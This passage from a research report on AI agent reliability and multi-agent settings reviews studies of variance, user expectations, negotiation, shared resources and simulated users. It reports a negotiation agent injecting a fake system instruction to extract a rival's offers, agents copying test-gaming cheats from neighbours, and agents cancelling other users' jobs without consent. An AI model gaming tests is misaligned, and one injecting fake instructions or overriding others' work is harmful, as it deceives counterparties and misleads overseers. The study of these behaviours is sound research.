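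Consistency still varies among the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested them on difficult programming tasks in unfamiliar code, where no model earned full credit in more than 26.6 percent of runs. Across runs of the same task, scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Fable's score on the whole benchmark was the most stable, varying by 0.4 points, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a stable average for an agent whose results on any given task are erratic.

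The claim that reliability lags behind capability is therefore sound for the models and tasks the Princeton team tested, but too broad for agents in general. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that any claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. The evidence may no longer hold once someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. "My agent is 90 percent reliable" meets none of these requirements. A claim that meets them would be "In 100 trials with this model and harness, my agent kept two loaves in the house on 90 days out of 100 on average, at bread prices between 3 and 6 coins."

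### Confidence after the fact

A more basic problem with the Princeton predictability score is that it doesn't measure whether users can predict anything. It uses the confidence the agent states only after finishing the task, with the full record of its work in view. In this report's terms, that is a warning of failure, which is part of reliability, rather than a forecast.

Rabanser and colleagues defend the method on practical grounds. Companies that sell access to leading models generally don't expose the models' internal calculations, so ordinary users have to rely on asking the agent. A warning after the fact comes too late if the agent has already sold the cart, but it is useful when the user can still act on it. For example, if an agent rates its confidence in a report it has written at 40 out of 100, the user can check the report before sending it.

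The score also rises with accuracy, even if the confidence ratings carry no information. An agent that always claims to be 100 percent confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on the tracker had an accuracy of 80.0 percent and a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 if it had said "80 percent" every time. Its discrimination score was 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5. Its ratings were therefore almost no help in identifying which tasks had gone wrong, although its combined score makes it look fairly predictable.

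A forecast is a better test of whether an agent has special insight into its own work. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed experiments and estimated the probability of a specified result. A separate model forecast the same results after reading only the starting paper and the agents' registered plans. The agents' forecasts were not measurably better than the separate model's. The agents had an average squared error of 0.192, and the combined forecast of six outside models did better, at 0.179. The overconfident models included GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident.

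Outside forecasters can also improve with training. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained models to read a single record of another model's reasoning and predict whether that model would give the same answer if run again. The trained models beat strong models that read the record without such training. Their predictions could warn a user about an erratic agent, but the best forecasters started as copies of the model they were predicting, so a developer would probably have to build them.

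### What users expect

Users predict how an agent will perform from what they have seen it do. Someone who watches an agent bargain well over bread may expect it to bargain well over a cart. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference. People first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

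For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. Errors changed people's minds more readily than correct answers did. An error on an easy question lowered their expectations for hard ones, but a correct answer to an easy question had little effect. This would be a sensible way to judge a person, but models' abilities follow a different pattern. Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question.

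Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can be worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with elementary ones, where it fails. Users of the first model have no such reason to trust it with calculus.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers trained a small model to imitate people's judgements and applied it to eight language models. For a hypothetical user who relied on a model whenever they were more than 50 percent confident in it, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For a user who required 99 percent confidence, failing to expect a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as failing to expect a right one. In that case GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca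 came first, at 0.392.

That gap is small, and the beliefs behind it came from the imitation of human judgement, not directly from people. The participants also saw only one answer, whereas a user who has followed an agent for a month has seen far more of its behaviour. The language models are now old, but the mechanism could still operate in stronger ones, because an agent that succeeds at almost everything gives its user few chances to learn where it fails.

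First-time users often misjudge how agents work as well as what they can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an AI agent tried several. Some thought they had to divide a task into steps and have the agent do them one at a time. Many felt that a lot depended on getting their first prompt right, which is a reasonable fear when users can't tell how the agent will interpret the prompt or when they will be able to step in.

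### Seeing the plan first

Showing users a plan before the agent acts may not improve these forecasts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents that acted as everyday assistants, with participants involved in the planning, the step-by-step execution, or both. Their involvement helped repair flawed plans and wrong actions, but it didn't significantly improve the calibration of their trust, meaning how well their trust matched whether the agent's work was correct. Users' judgment was worst when the plan was poor.

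A preview can therefore give users more control without helping them predict the outcome. A user who deletes "sell the tools" from a plan changes what the agent will do, even if they cannot tell whether the rest of the plan will work.

Explanations may not help much either. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared a conventional planning program with a language model. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust in the conventional program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 during the study, while their trust in the language model stayed at about 4. Adding explanations to the model's plans made no significant difference. Trust is only a rough guide to how well people can predict an agent, since they can trust it more without predicting it any better.

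A plan also covers only the conditions its author expected. The town agent's plan for day 20 might have been accurate and still left out what the agent would do when the price of bread doubled overnight. A better preview for a long-running agent would show how it intends to respond to a few such events. To test the preview, researchers could ask users to predict the agent's response to events it doesn't cover, both before and after seeing it.

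### The same decisions in different stories

Even experience with an agent in one setting may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three games with the same structure but different stories. The agent investigates a disease on an island, fixes a computer fault at a company, or solves a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game had four stages and six locations, and the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move.

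Three models each played with ten character descriptions, for a total of 1,890 sessions. Agents varied in how much they read, talked and tested, and the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of this variation as the character description did. Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. Their choices were equivalent in every game, so these habits probably came from what the models had learned about doctors, technicians and detectives.

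The results only partly support the defence that an agent might reasonably treat the story as evidence of what the game rewards. For example, it might test for fingerprints in the mansion because a real detective would be wise to do so. Reading more went with success in the computer game, but two of the three models did worse in disease-game sessions where they talked more, and two did worse in the mansion when they tested more. These are correlations, however, and an agent may have talked more because it was already stuck.

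Character descriptions still had a large effect within a single game. For one model in the disease game, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the description. But these effects rarely carried over from one game to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten characters from their behaviour in one game identified them correctly in another 10.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Knowing how a "methodical" agent behaved in one game would therefore have done little to help a user predict its behaviour in the next.

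Descriptions that named actions produced more consistent behaviour across games. The most consistent character preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion". When Wang and colleagues replaced these words with abstract phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", the similarity of its behaviour across games fell from 0.22 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. Agents explicitly ordered to spend at least 60 percent of their actions on one activity did more of it in eight of nine tests, but how much more depended on the story.

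The story's influence was predictable. Before testing a fourth game, set in a kitchen, the researchers predicted that agents would talk more than the average for the other three, because people associate cooking with working together. Talking made up 21.3 percent of actions, compared with an average of 17.7 percent in the others. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the size of these effects may have changed. But the kitchen result gives users a rule of thumb for unfamiliar settings, which is to consider what people in such stories usually do as well as the character description.

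### When surprise is welcome

Some users don't want a predictable agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. Players get bored with a villain who always attacks from the left. Part of the charm of Generative Agents was that Maria invited Klaus without being told to.

These users want to be unsure which of several acceptable things an agent will do, but sure that it will stay within the acceptable range. Klaus's invitation was a pleasant surprise because it suited Maria's character and harmed nobody. Few players would enjoy being equally unsure whether a character will obey "never spend my savings" or stop when told to. The die agent would suit a game, since the player knows the range of things it might do and can plan for a day of fishing. The comma agent's surprises depend on a detail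 that has no meaning in the story, and the player can learn nothing from them, so it would be a poor fit.

Variety also helps in exploration, if someone can check the attempts and discard the bad ones. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was more consistent, earning full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. A user who can restart a simulated town five times and keep the best result might prefer Opus. In a town shared by many users, Astra's consistency would matter more because nobody can restart the world for one user.

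Competition is another reason to make an agent unpredictable. If rival agents can tell that the baker buys flour every Monday, they can buy it on Sunday and raise the price. The baker's user might then tell it to buy on a random day each week and never spend more than 50 coins. Rivals can't predict the day, but the user still knows which days are possible, how likely each one is and the most the baker can spend.

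## Many users' agents in one environment

In a shared environment, a user's instructions can determine what their own agent does, but the result also depends on what other users' agents do. If rival agents buy up the flour on Sunday, the baker's user still controls when the baker buys, but the flour costs more.

### Ten agents on a lake

Suppose a lake holds 100 fish. After each fishing season, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100. Ten users each have an agent there. Each user writes, "Catch 6 fish a season," and all ten agents obey.

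| Season | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 at most | 0 |

Only 40 fish are left in the third season, but the users asked for 60. If the agents take all 40, none remain to breed. A catch of 5 each would have lasted, because the 50 fish left over would double to 100 each season. Each user would have had 15 fish after three seasons instead of an average of 16, but 20 instead of 16 after four seasons.

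A single user can't prevent the collapse. If one of the ten foresees it and tells their agent to catch 5 fish, the first three seasons start with 100, 82 and 46 fish, and 46 is too few for the total catch of 59. If that agent stops fishing altogether, the shortage comes one season later. One user can cause a collapse, however, if their agent catches 6 fish while the other nine catch 5. The seasons then start with 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 fish, with each drop twice the one before, and the sixth season falls short.

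Smarter agents wouldn't necessarily help, because when an agent leaves a fish in the lake, its user gives up that fish now, while all ten users share the benefit later. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three games with this kind of conflict. In one, a shared stock recovers fully if everyone limits what they take, and disappears for good if everyone takes as much as possible in the first round.

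The researchers told three small models to be, for example, "altruistic" or "selfish". Each model wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into code. In a further simulation, 512 users could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low. This could happen without any agent misreading or disobeying an instruction. However, the players were anonymous and had no way to communicate, so they couldn't make agreements or shun those who took too much.

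### Everyone buys FEET

Agents on the trading platform DX Terminal Pro affected one another through the market. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the token FEET within one hour. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but according to Barton and colleagues, all the agents read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw.

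This rush was far above the platform's average of about 600 blockchain actions an hour across all 12 tokens. Agents also sold in waves. The largest wave had 438 sales of the token POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. The total of 3,878 waves is weaker evidence of herding, because ten agents selling the same token within ten minutes counted as a wave. The average token had up to eight trades in ten minutes, so a popular one could reach that threshold on an ordinary day.

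The agents had three things in common that could each have caused the rush:

- **The model.** Market conditions that led one agent to buy FEET would tend to lead others to buy it too.
- **The prompt.** All the agents read the same general rules, and a single early sentence could sway their reasoning, as the tests before the launch had shown.
- **The data.** A jump in trading volume reached every agent within minutes.

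Barton and colleagues don't separate these causes. Human traders also rush into the same asset without sharing a model or a prompt, so the data alone might have caused the agents to do the same. Researchers could test this by replaying the hour with half the agents on a different model, then with the prompt in a different order, then with the trading volume hidden.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. A could complete six jobs and B two. In one condition with Anthropic's small model Haiku, the agents saw a record of a successful job at A, and all nine chose A in all 24 trials. Each time, they completed six jobs and left B idle. Choosing A was a sensible response to the record, but completing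 eight jobs required some agents to choose differently from the rest. If each agent had chosen B with a probability of two in nine, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

The agents on DX Terminal Pro had different instructions, settings and holdings, and often traded in opposite directions. Barton and colleagues found that 92.9 percent of trades fell in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. A market can therefore have buyers and sellers even if every agent runs on the same model.

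Herding could still have been common, because a single sale was enough to make a period count as two-sided. If each trade had a 95 percent chance of being a purchase, more than 99 percent of periods with 100 trades would still include at least one sale. An agent could have followed its user's instruction to "buy whatever is rising" perfectly and paid a price that other buyers had already pushed up.

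### Negotiating with someone else's agent

In a negotiation, the other agent can also refuse. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which more than 250 people wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. The three final scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

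GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. Agents with more dominant prompts earned more points when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in a journal, gives examples. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" told the agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. The agent was ruthless, as its author intended, but this led other agents to routinely walk away, so it struggled to gain much for itself. "Therapist 2.0" did well with a prompt that told it to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal.

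The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by working out its priorities and when it would walk away, and it reached a deal 81 percent of the time. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", was best at claiming value for itself. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and promising the answer would stay hidden. More generally, any text an agent reads from other agents can compete with its own user's instructions.

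The link between warmth and success is a correlation, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. A stronger test would add the same friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating anyway.

Bargaining studies are easier to interpret when all participants have the same goal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had participants write instructions for agents buying and selling the same used car. The seller could otherwise trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide if their agents reached a deal and gained nothing if they didn't. Each participant wrote a prompt for each role, could test the prompts as often as they liked,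 and earned a bonus based on the agents' average gain.

The results of such deals varied at least as much when agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves. Users' characteristics explained about 16.9 percent of the variation. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, gender and personality were among the predictors, even though the agents had no information about them. The prompts, converted into lists of numbers, explained 63 percent. Such lists are usually long and can fit chance variation more easily than a few personal traits can, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

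Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to write instructions that make an agent serve one's aims. This skill can raise one user's gain but not everyone's, because each dollar the buyer's agent saves is a dollar less for the seller. Even if every user wrote a perfect prompt, the average gain could not exceed $2,000 per side. Better prompts could help everyone only by preventing negotiations from failing.

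In a related experiment Anthropic ran in 2026, 69 employees had $100 each to spend on one another's belongings, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that Claude interviewed the participants and the company turned their answers into prompts for their agents. The agents traded in four parallel markets. In two, all of them ran on the large model Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting the small model Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

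Practical Ecommerce reports that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase. People with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They couldn't see what a stronger agent would have paid for the same item.

Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference. Both results could be right if a better model helps mainly when the other agent has a weaker one. Project Deal assigned models at random, so it is better evidence about the effect of models than the negotiation competition is about the effect of warm prompts, but its sample of 69 employees from one company is narrow.

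Other successors study the user's role in a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares agents that advise people, coach them or negotiate in their place. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how an agent negotiates.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether agents find workable compromises between users who share a resource, using 77 scenarios across four environments. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The study covered up to five models and usually ran each scenario 20 times.

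The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The teams in it could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
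| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, groups of people shared a food order or booking, and one person in each group had a particular request. The single agent fulfilled that request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. Many agents sharing the computing budget did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at some point fell from 66 percent with four users to 10 percent with sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models were more assertive, cancelling or reducing other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

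Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score measures the total value of the group's work, so it can rise even when some users lose control of what they asked for, as when a user's job disappears overnight.

With the shared orders, messages often arrived too late. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 percent of runs, but the request was in its context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent. The researchers reran failed episodes with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams fulfilled the request in 73.1 percent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 percent of unchanged reruns. When only a designated lead could check out, the rate was 47.4 percent, almost the same as in the unchanged reruns.

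A lead did help with the computing budget, where the problem was that nobody set priorities. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight scored higher than the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. At the clinic, better instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3. These instructions included a rule against putting off urgent patients. The single agent might also have improved with them.

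Messaging didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message each other scored 81.0 percent, compared with 69.5 percent for teams whose agents could, in the episodes that both types of team ran. The agents without messaging could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

A single agent serves every user and also has all their requests in one context, so its advantage over separate agents may come partly from having more information. Some users might still prefer their own agent, especially if a shared agent would drop their jobs first.

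### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can fail as a team even when they all work for the same person. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of those cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

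Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, would therefore have been a poor way to predict what a team would do on another task.

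Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. In an analysis of all five models together, a single agent had a 24-point advantage over a team on the sepsis task. The advantage shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

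This is good evidence for the explanation, but not proof. The researchers didn't randomly assign which teams would test their own work, and they relied on another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the logs. The explanation also fitted the news task less well, since the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there only with Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding a group chat helped only some models, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team, compared with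 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone.

Having a lead made one agent responsible for the whole program. The document seems to have made all the agents more cautious, but it barely affected how often they tested the program or found harm. A lead can also steer a team badly, as when Ada kept the Civ50 colony indoors. In this experiment, the lead had a specific duty and the authority to carry it out.

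### Cheating between neighbours

Agents can also learn from one another to break their instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They could report the fault or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Every agent had a standing rule against cheating in this way.

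When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. If the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent after one round to 30 percent after four. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

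Part of that last gap could arise because cheating may have been easier on some problems, so agents working on those would have cheated more and also had more cheating neighbours. But Vaid's other experiments randomly varied what agents saw and found the same effect. Still, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats still copied the approach. A rejected cheat no longer suggests that cheating is allowed, but it still shows agents how to do it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce copying further.

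Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The choice of model may therefore protect a user more than an extra sentence in the prompt. However, Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model.

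### What users and operators can control

A user can control their own agent's actions and limit their potential losses. On the lake, they can decide how much their agent catches and when it should look for other work. An instruction such as "If the lake starts a season with fewer than 90 fish, get a job at the bakery" would take effect in the second season, before the shortage. It would make the user less dependent on the lake, but wouldn't save the lake itself.

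A large enough group of users can control the result if its members keep their agreement. Suppose seven of the ten agree to catch 4 fish each and the other three continue to catch 6. The total is 46, which the lake can sustain. The seven would be better off than after a collapse, but they would have to accept that the other three each catch 50% more than they do. Members also give up some freedom to instruct their own agents, and they need a way to check whether the others are keeping the agreement.

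Agreeing on priorities can also help. In the code queue that Paliskara and colleagues studied, once all the Opus 5 agents knew the order of priority, they did about as well without a lead as with one. Teams with a lead reached 97 percent of the best possible value when the last item was cut at the start.

The operator of an environment can set rules that apply to everyone's agents. It can cap the total catch at 50, make agents read their messages before placing an order, or keep untested work from being labelled as accepted. The rules have to cover what agents do in total as well as what each agent does. On DX Terminal Pro, all 1,544 buyers of FEET could have stayed within their own maximum trade size and still caused the rush. An hourly limit on total purchases of any one token would have slowed it, but would also have stopped some agents from buying when their users' instructions told them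 to.

An operator's control of the result also depends on understanding the environment. If disease slowed the fish's growth so that their number rose by only half after each season, a cap of 50 would no longer be safe. The stock would be 100 at the start of the first season, 75 at the start of the second and 37 at the start of the third. There would again be too few fish in the third season, even though every agent obeyed both its user and the operator.

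## What results from simulations show

Someone who had tested the cap of 50 fish only while the lake was healthy would have good results and a wrong forecast for the seasons after a disease. Much of the evidence about instructing agents comes from simulations, and people usually want to apply it somewhere else. Their inference runs like this:

1. Agents followed their instructions in the simulation.
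2. The simulation resembles the later setting in the respects that affect whether agents follow instructions.
3. Agents will therefore follow their instructions in the later setting.

The premise that agents follow their instructions often has good support. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave agents in a simulated stock market different strategies and found that the agents followed them consistently.

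The second premise is harder to establish, because a simulation can resemble one later setting and not another. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, had language models trade in a classic laboratory market. The models priced the asset near its fundamental value, whereas people in such experiments often bid it far above that. Simulations with these agents would therefore predict human markets poorly, though they could still predict markets of similar agents well.

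Bad results from a simulation, like good ones, apply to real work only if the simulation is similar enough to that work. Fortune (2026) reported that a simulated society of Grok agents had committed 183 crimes and died out within four days, and called the experiment a cautionary tale for companies that let agents run whole business processes. An agent that processes invoices also works for long periods under rules, but it doesn't have to compete with other agents for survival.

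### Language models in the user's place

In many experiments, another language model plays the user, as in τ-bench, the customer-service simulation that the Princeton team used. This model receives a private brief with a customer's goal and circumstances, and writes the customer's messages. The agent sees those messages, its tools and the company's rules. Afterwards, software checks whether the company's database matches what a correct agent would have left.

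Simulated customers cost very little. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, put one of the better small models at about 1.75 cents per conversation, so 64,000 conversations would cost about $1,100. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, allowed people 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, 64,000 conversations would take about 10,000 hours. A developer can also change the agent and test it with the same simulated customers the next day.

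Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, argue that a simulated user can be useful without being perfect. They add that language models tend to simulate "superusers", who know more than most people and express themselves too well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describe a system in which one model plays the user, the agent and the environment. It produced more than 90,000 steps of training data without access to a real environment. When the same model plays both the user and the agent, they may share the same misunderstandings, and the training data would not reveal them.

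Models that play users in simulations often depart from their instructions. Jain and Sandhu tested seven models as customers on 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The most common fault was giving information too early. One customer opened with a name and phone number, although its instructions said to wait until the agent asked. Another told the agent it was turning off its phone's Airplane Mode but never did. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also write in *EAU* that simulated users drift from their assigned character and improvise answers to questions that the task doesn't cover.

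These faults change what a test measures. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent depending on which model played the customer. Giving information early hardly affected the score, but in successful conversations it led the agent to make about one fewer tool call on average. A task meant to test whether an agent collects the facts it needs may therefore test only whether it can use facts it is given. About a quarter of successful conversations included a breach of the brief. That figure is approximate because a single Claude model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person checked a sample.

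Cai and colleagues sometimes simulated the user with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules release a fact only when the agent's message meets a stated condition, so the simulated user can't reveal a phone number too early. But like the parser in *Zork*, a rule-based user can respond only to what its designer foresaw, so the researchers used both kinds.

### How real people differ

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest one.

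People wrote shorter and less polite messages than GPT-4o did. Of the people's messages, 29 percent were short and 15 percent were polite, compared with 1 percent and 49 percent of GPT-4o's. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", where a model would add an email address, an order number and a date. People complained when they were annoyed, whereas models tended to suggest another approach.

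More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. On a 0 to 100 index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When the researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more human and others less so. Richer descriptions worked better in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), where models given extended life stories made choices in cooperation games that were closer to those in human studies.

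Zhou and colleagues also found that people and software disagreed about which conversations were successful. People rated as successful 70.6 percent of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and rated a third of those it marked as passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is clearly right, because the software accepts only one final state and may reject a reasonable alternative, while a customer can be satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong record. The first premise of the inference, that agents followed their instructions, therefore depends on who judges.

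Tests with simulated users can come close to an agent's average success rate with people while underestimating its success on some tasks and overestimating it on others. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those GPT-4o had never completed in five attempts with a simulated user to those it had always completed. Its average with simulated users was therefore 50 percent, and its average with people in the United States was 45.2 percent. But with people, it succeeded on 30.8 percent of attempts at the tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and on only 39.0 percent of attempts at tasks where its simulated rate was 60 percent.

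Chance probably explains part of the first gap. An agent with a 20 percent chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have been difficult but possible. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second gap, although each level had only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also found differences between groups of people that simulating a single customer would not reveal. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second is based on only 22 people. Differences between participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria and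 those from the United States were not statistically significant.

The people in both studies were also role-playing, with no parcel to return or refund to lose, so actual customers may differ from them too. Claudius, a Claude agent that runs vending machines in Anthropic's offices, dealt with people who wanted something for themselves. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, employees often tricked it, and one got $200 out of it by claiming that it had already agreed to a discount. A developer could include a dishonest customer in a brief, but would have to think of the customer's trick in advance.

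### Play money and real money

DX Terminal Pro had a predecessor, DX Terminal, which ran in May 2025. According to DXRG's *DX Terminal Launches a Retro-Futurist Simulation Where AI Traders Rule the Markets*, its currency, WEBCOIN, had no value outside the game. The two events have similar names and similar numbers of human participants, but their designs differ a great deal:

| | DX Terminal | DX Terminal Pro |
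|---|---|---|
| Money | Play money | Users' own ETH |
| People | About 3,500 | 3,505 |
| Agents | 36,651 | 3,505 |
| Tokens | 5,777, created by agents | 12, fixed at the start |
| Activity | 2.07 million simulated trades | Roughly 300,000 blockchain actions |

Herding occurred with both play money and real money. Barton and colleagues report that in the play-money market, a few tokens drew most of the attention, while most never attracted many traders. With real money, the agents rushed to buy FEET and sold POOPCOIN in waves.

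Barton and colleagues accept that the first event couldn't show whether agents would trade reliably with real money, and they treat it as experience for designing the second. The first event also couldn't show how people instruct an agent when their own savings are at risk. A language model has nothing to lose either way, so real money probably matters mainly because of how it affects users, who may write more careful strategies, check on their agents more often or withdraw.

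The comparison can't isolate the effect of money, because too much else changed between the two events. The average participant had about ten agents in the first event and one in the second. The list of tokens was open in the first and fixed in the second, and the developers built the second event using what they had learned from the first. If herding had occurred in only one market, it would have been unclear whether money or one of these other differences was the cause.

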